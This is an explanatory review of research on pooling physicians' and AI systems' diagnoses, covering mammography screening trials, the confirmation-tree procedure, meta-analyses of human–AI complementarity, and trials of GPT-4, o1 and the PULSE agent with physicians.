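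A good threshold can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Google's mammography system at two London screening services, where it did not affect patients' care. The researchers had set the threshold using scans from 2016, but the trial took place in 2023. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a confirmation tree, every AI false alarm that the first doctor doesn't share takes up a second doctor's time.

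### Is human approval worth the lost accuracy?

Berger and colleagues do not recommend using the machine alone, although it was more accurate in all their tests. They argue that people prefer to trust other people with serious decisions, that laws and professional guidelines call for accountability, and that even advanced AI systems can be biased or fail unexpectedly. The tree's final answer is always one that at least one person chose. They give rules for when an organisation should replace one doctor, or a small group of doctors, with the tree, but no rule for the harder choice between the tree and the machine.

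Calling a second doctor can add errors when the AI is much more accurate than the doctors. If the doctors are right 80% of the time and the AI 97%, the doctors would correct about 19 of the AI's errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 39 new ones. The hospital would pay for more than 1,200 human judgments and get about 20 more wrong diagnoses than with the AI alone.

The tree limits the harm if the machine becomes less accurate. If the same machine's accuracy dropped to 50%, perhaps because a clinic had bought a new scanner, the tree's accuracy would drop to 80%, the level of a single doctor. A hospital relying on the machine alone would be right half the time until somebody noticed. This protection seems a better argument for the tree than public trust, because it directly concerns patients' safety. The argument is weaker if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for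 doctors.

People and AI often make the same mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated calling a second person only when the first disagreed with the AI, using ten datasets, four of them medical. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. If errors were independent, the second person would be right about equally often in both situations. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, no second person looks at the case.

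These tiebreakers were only simulated. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at practice in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres. The AI replaced the second of the two usual readers, and pairs of readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed recalls on which the AI and the first reader agreed. Unlike the tree's second doctor, the pairs could see what the AI had marked.

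The arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers, and the researchers estimate that it would cut reading time by about 40%. The deciding pairs correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected 93 recalls of women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. In 80 of the 93, the cancer had come to light only after the original screening, through symptoms or at the next round, so acting on the AI's recall might have caught it years earlier. Some of these rejections were understandable, because the AI had failed to mark the tumour in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew its location. Trials in live screening have begun in England, including one that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

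Whatever its accuracy, the tree strengthens accountability, because the first doctor has to reach a diagnosis without knowing the AI's answer and so cannot simply approve it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a person formally reviews a system's decisions but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to challenge them. The tree prevents one version of this, in which the reviewer just clicks "accept", but it doesn't give a hurried doctor more time.

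Agreeing with an AI is also different from overseeing it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's outputs and to override or disregard them. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports. In the tree, the first doctor never sees the AI's output, and overriding it takes two doctors. A hospital could add a way for either doctor to question the result, but Berger and colleagues did not test that version of the procedure.

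It would also have to settle who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis when the first doctor was right but the second agreed with the AI.

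## When doctors see the AI's answer, and when the AI improves

In the center's simulations, doctors gave their diagnoses without knowing the AI's answer, and a fixed rule combined the two. With most AI tools for medical decisions, the doctor instead reads the AI's recommendation and decides how to use it. Whether this is more accurate than the AI alone depends on how well doctors use advice, which simulations that pool independent diagnoses can't measure.

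### What people do with AI advice

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 74 studies, with 370 experimental conditions, in which people worked with an AI system's output on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not make the combination better than both.

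*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The team, which includes Herzog and Kurvers, re-examined all 74 studies for features that help or hinder learning. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 included conditions with feedback on the right answers.

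The reanalysis measures complementarity with Hedges' g, the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between the human–AI combination and the better partner alone. A negative value means the combination did worse than the better partner would have done alone.

| Conditions | Number | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
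| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that the combination did worse than the better partner alone, by about a third of a standard deviation, when people saw explanations but never learned whether the AI had been right. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either partner alone, but the interval for that gain includes zero. There is stronger evidence that these two groups differ (by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

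One plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to distrust. But none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The reanalysis compares different studies, and those with feedback may also have used tasks better suited to human–AI combinations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original review's other factors added, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't show that feedback caused the better results.

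They also looked at three studies with data on individual trials. Participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals about its reliability. Following the AI more often brings the combination closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed that accuracy, people must also learn when the AI is wrong.

Clinics would struggle to provide the kind of feedback that experiments can. Learning suffers when feedback is late or unreliable, and a doctor may find out months later, or never, that a diagnosis was wrong. A chatbot can't make up for this by itself because, as Herzog pointed out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), its answers "can be wrong and do not constitute independent feedback".

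### Why pooling can work when advice does not

The review and the pooling studies are compatible because the review measured how well people use an AI's output, while the pooling studies combined answers that people and AIs gave separately.

Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI system in 85. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 25, only the doctor in 10 and neither in 5. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctor switches to them in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 20% of the cases where only the doctor was initially right. The doctor gains 15 correct answers and loses 2, for a total of 83. That is 13 more than the doctor got without advice, but 2 fewer than the AI gets alone. If the doctor had switched in 80% of the cases where only the AI was right, the total would have been 88, which is better than either alone.

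A formula can combine diagnoses without information about which member is right in a particular case. In the 2025 study, it could keep a model's first choices at the top of the list and add a physician's diagnosis below them. This advantage requires ranked lists or several members. If one doctor and one AI system each give a single answer, a formula with fixed weights always picks the answer of the member with the larger weight.

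Berger and colleagues write that complementarity is well documented "whenever" a statistical method combines independent human and AI judgments. That is too strong, because the center's own confirmation tree combines such judgments and did not achieve complementarity.

### Trials of physicians using language models

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first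 impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

A better procedure might help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a customised version of GPT-4 on the same kind of cases. The system analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see the AI's analysis before giving their own or to answer first, with the option to revise afterwards.

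Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's output and revising their answers. The 75% baseline came from the same physicians rather than a separate group without AI, so part of their improvement could have come from taking a second look.

The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the physicians' scores, but the researchers scored only 30 of its answers, too few to rule out a modest gap. The trial therefore found that physicians benefited, but did not show complementarity. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

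The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first and in 3% when the AI did. This happened even though the model was instructed to ignore the physician's answer while making its own analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how such influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse.

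A hospital that wants to pool a physician's diagnosis with an AI model's should keep the physician's diagnosis out of the model's prompt. Otherwise the model may repeat the physician's opinion, and the pooling rule will count it twice.

### When an AI agent corrected and misled specialists

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of rare endocrine disease. PULSE does a kind of pooling internally. Its language model produces eight rounds of possible diagnoses and merges those that mean the same thing. It then searches the medical literature for evidence on the leading candidates and gives a final answer.

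PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 57.3% of cases. The one senior specialist in the study reached 65.9%, while junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%. Five junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed the cases again. All five improved, scoring between 47.6% and 56.1%, but none matched PULSE.

Seeing PULSE's output led the five doctors to correct between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, but also to abandon some right ones. Huang and colleagues call such switches rare, but they do not appear to have been rare for at least one doctor. The most experienced of the five was right in 46.3% of cases before seeing the output. Correcting 35.4% of the errors, the lowest rate in the group, would have raised this to about 65%. Since nobody finished above 56.1%, this doctor must have abandoned at least about a fifth of the diagnoses that had been right.

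Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. The best of them was right in 51 cases, against PULSE's 47. This doctor achieved complementarity, but a lead of four cases could easily be chance, especially for the best of six people. The six doctors' final answers generally matched PULSE's less closely than those of the doctors who had first diagnosed the cases alone. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the timing of the advice may not explain this difference.

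Advice can also narrow the differences between doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. Consultant haematologists scored better than the least experienced doctors beforehand, but afterwards the groups did not differ significantly. This is useful if a junior doctor is on duty. But if the hospital pools the revised answers, each additional doctor may add less, because all of them have drawn on the same advice.

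### A stronger model in the emergency room

GPT-4 was also one of the models in the 2025 pooling study, so these trials provide little evidence about whether doctors can still improve on stronger models. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, from late 2024, in six experiments. *Science* published the results in April 2026, after OpenAI had replaced o1. The 2024 preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

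One experiment used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each wrote differential diagnoses from the information available at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

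| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led most clearly on arrival, when there was least information. At admission, its lead over the better physician was only two patients.

News coverage often quoted a larger gap from another experiment. On five cases about managing a patient's care, an early version called o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which reproduces a letter to *Science*, argues that the scoring favoured long answers. One question offered 19 points across 22 items and took none away for unnecessary tests, so a model could gain points by listing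 everything. The letter also criticises the use of physicians' scores from an earlier study with different graders, and makes the same criticism of every other experiment except the one in the emergency department.

These objections considerably weaken the 89% to 34% comparison. They weaken the emergency results less, because the physicians and the model worked on the same cases and had the same graders. The scoring there also gave credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, so longer lists could have raised the model's score. But when judging where a list came from, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, which suggests that the model's lists were not conspicuously longer.

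Specialists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* pointed out other limitations. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed that the model gave second opinions from text and did not manage patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the researchers had not analysed where or for which patients the model failed.

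That analysis would also help to show what a physician could add. o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients when they arrived. Based on the published totals, the better physician could have found it in all 25 or in none. The study produced independent lists from two physicians and a model for the same patients, as a test of pooling requires, but Brodeur and colleagues reported only how each did alone.

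### What a physician could still add

No published study appears to have measured how much a physician's independent diagnosis adds to a 2026 model when a fixed rule combines them. The closest is a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, which tested five models, including o1, on 35 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. According to *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, resident physicians first listed their own diagnoses. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often when given the residents' pooled lists. A single resident's list sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse.

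This suggests that the residents knew things the models had missed, though some of the gain may have come from giving the models another attempt. The approach also differs from the center's method, because the models took the lists as input and determined how to use them.

Sant Joan de Déu, a Spanish children's hospital, reported that accuracy was highest, at 94.3%, when clinicians' expertise complemented AI tools that had extra clinical information (*AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy*, Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). The result depended on both the clinicians and the extra information, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians contributed.

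The possible gain from adding a physician shrinks as models improve. In the 2025 study, a single physician could have added at most about 10 percentage points to the best model, by supplying the diagnosis in about 30% of the cases it missed. If a newer model missed 15% of cases and the physician still knew the answer in 30% of them, the maximum gain would be roughly 4.5 points. If the model missed only 5%, it would be roughly 1.5 points. The gain could be smaller still if the cases a better model misses are also harder for physicians.

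Frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee that a physician will be useful either. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* compared physicians with several models on diagnostic puzzles that include medical images. Physicians and models agreed little beyond chance, but when they disagreed, the models usually did better. For every case in which physicians did better than Claude 3.7, Anthropic's model from early 2025, there were 15.4 in which Claude did better. A rule for when to side with the physicians would have to reliably identify the 6% of these cases in which they did better.

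Physicians also differ a great deal in accuracy. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, the Doctorina system gave the right first diagnosis more often than each of eight physicians, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Pooling works best among members of similar accuracy, so the physician closest to Doctorina would be a much better partner for it than the one furthest behind. But 28 to 30 cases per physician are too few to identify that partner reliably.

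Even recent systems leave many rare diseases undiagnosed. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with referral letters for patients whose diseases had gone undiagnosed despite extensive examination. The system named the specific disease or gene in only eight of 26 cases where the letter did not mention the eventual diagnosis. Such cases leave plenty of room for improvement, but adding another doctor's opinion might not help much, because the patients' own doctors had not solved them either.

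These written tests may understate what a doctor who has examined the patient could contribute. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. Physicians in a text-only study don't have that information.
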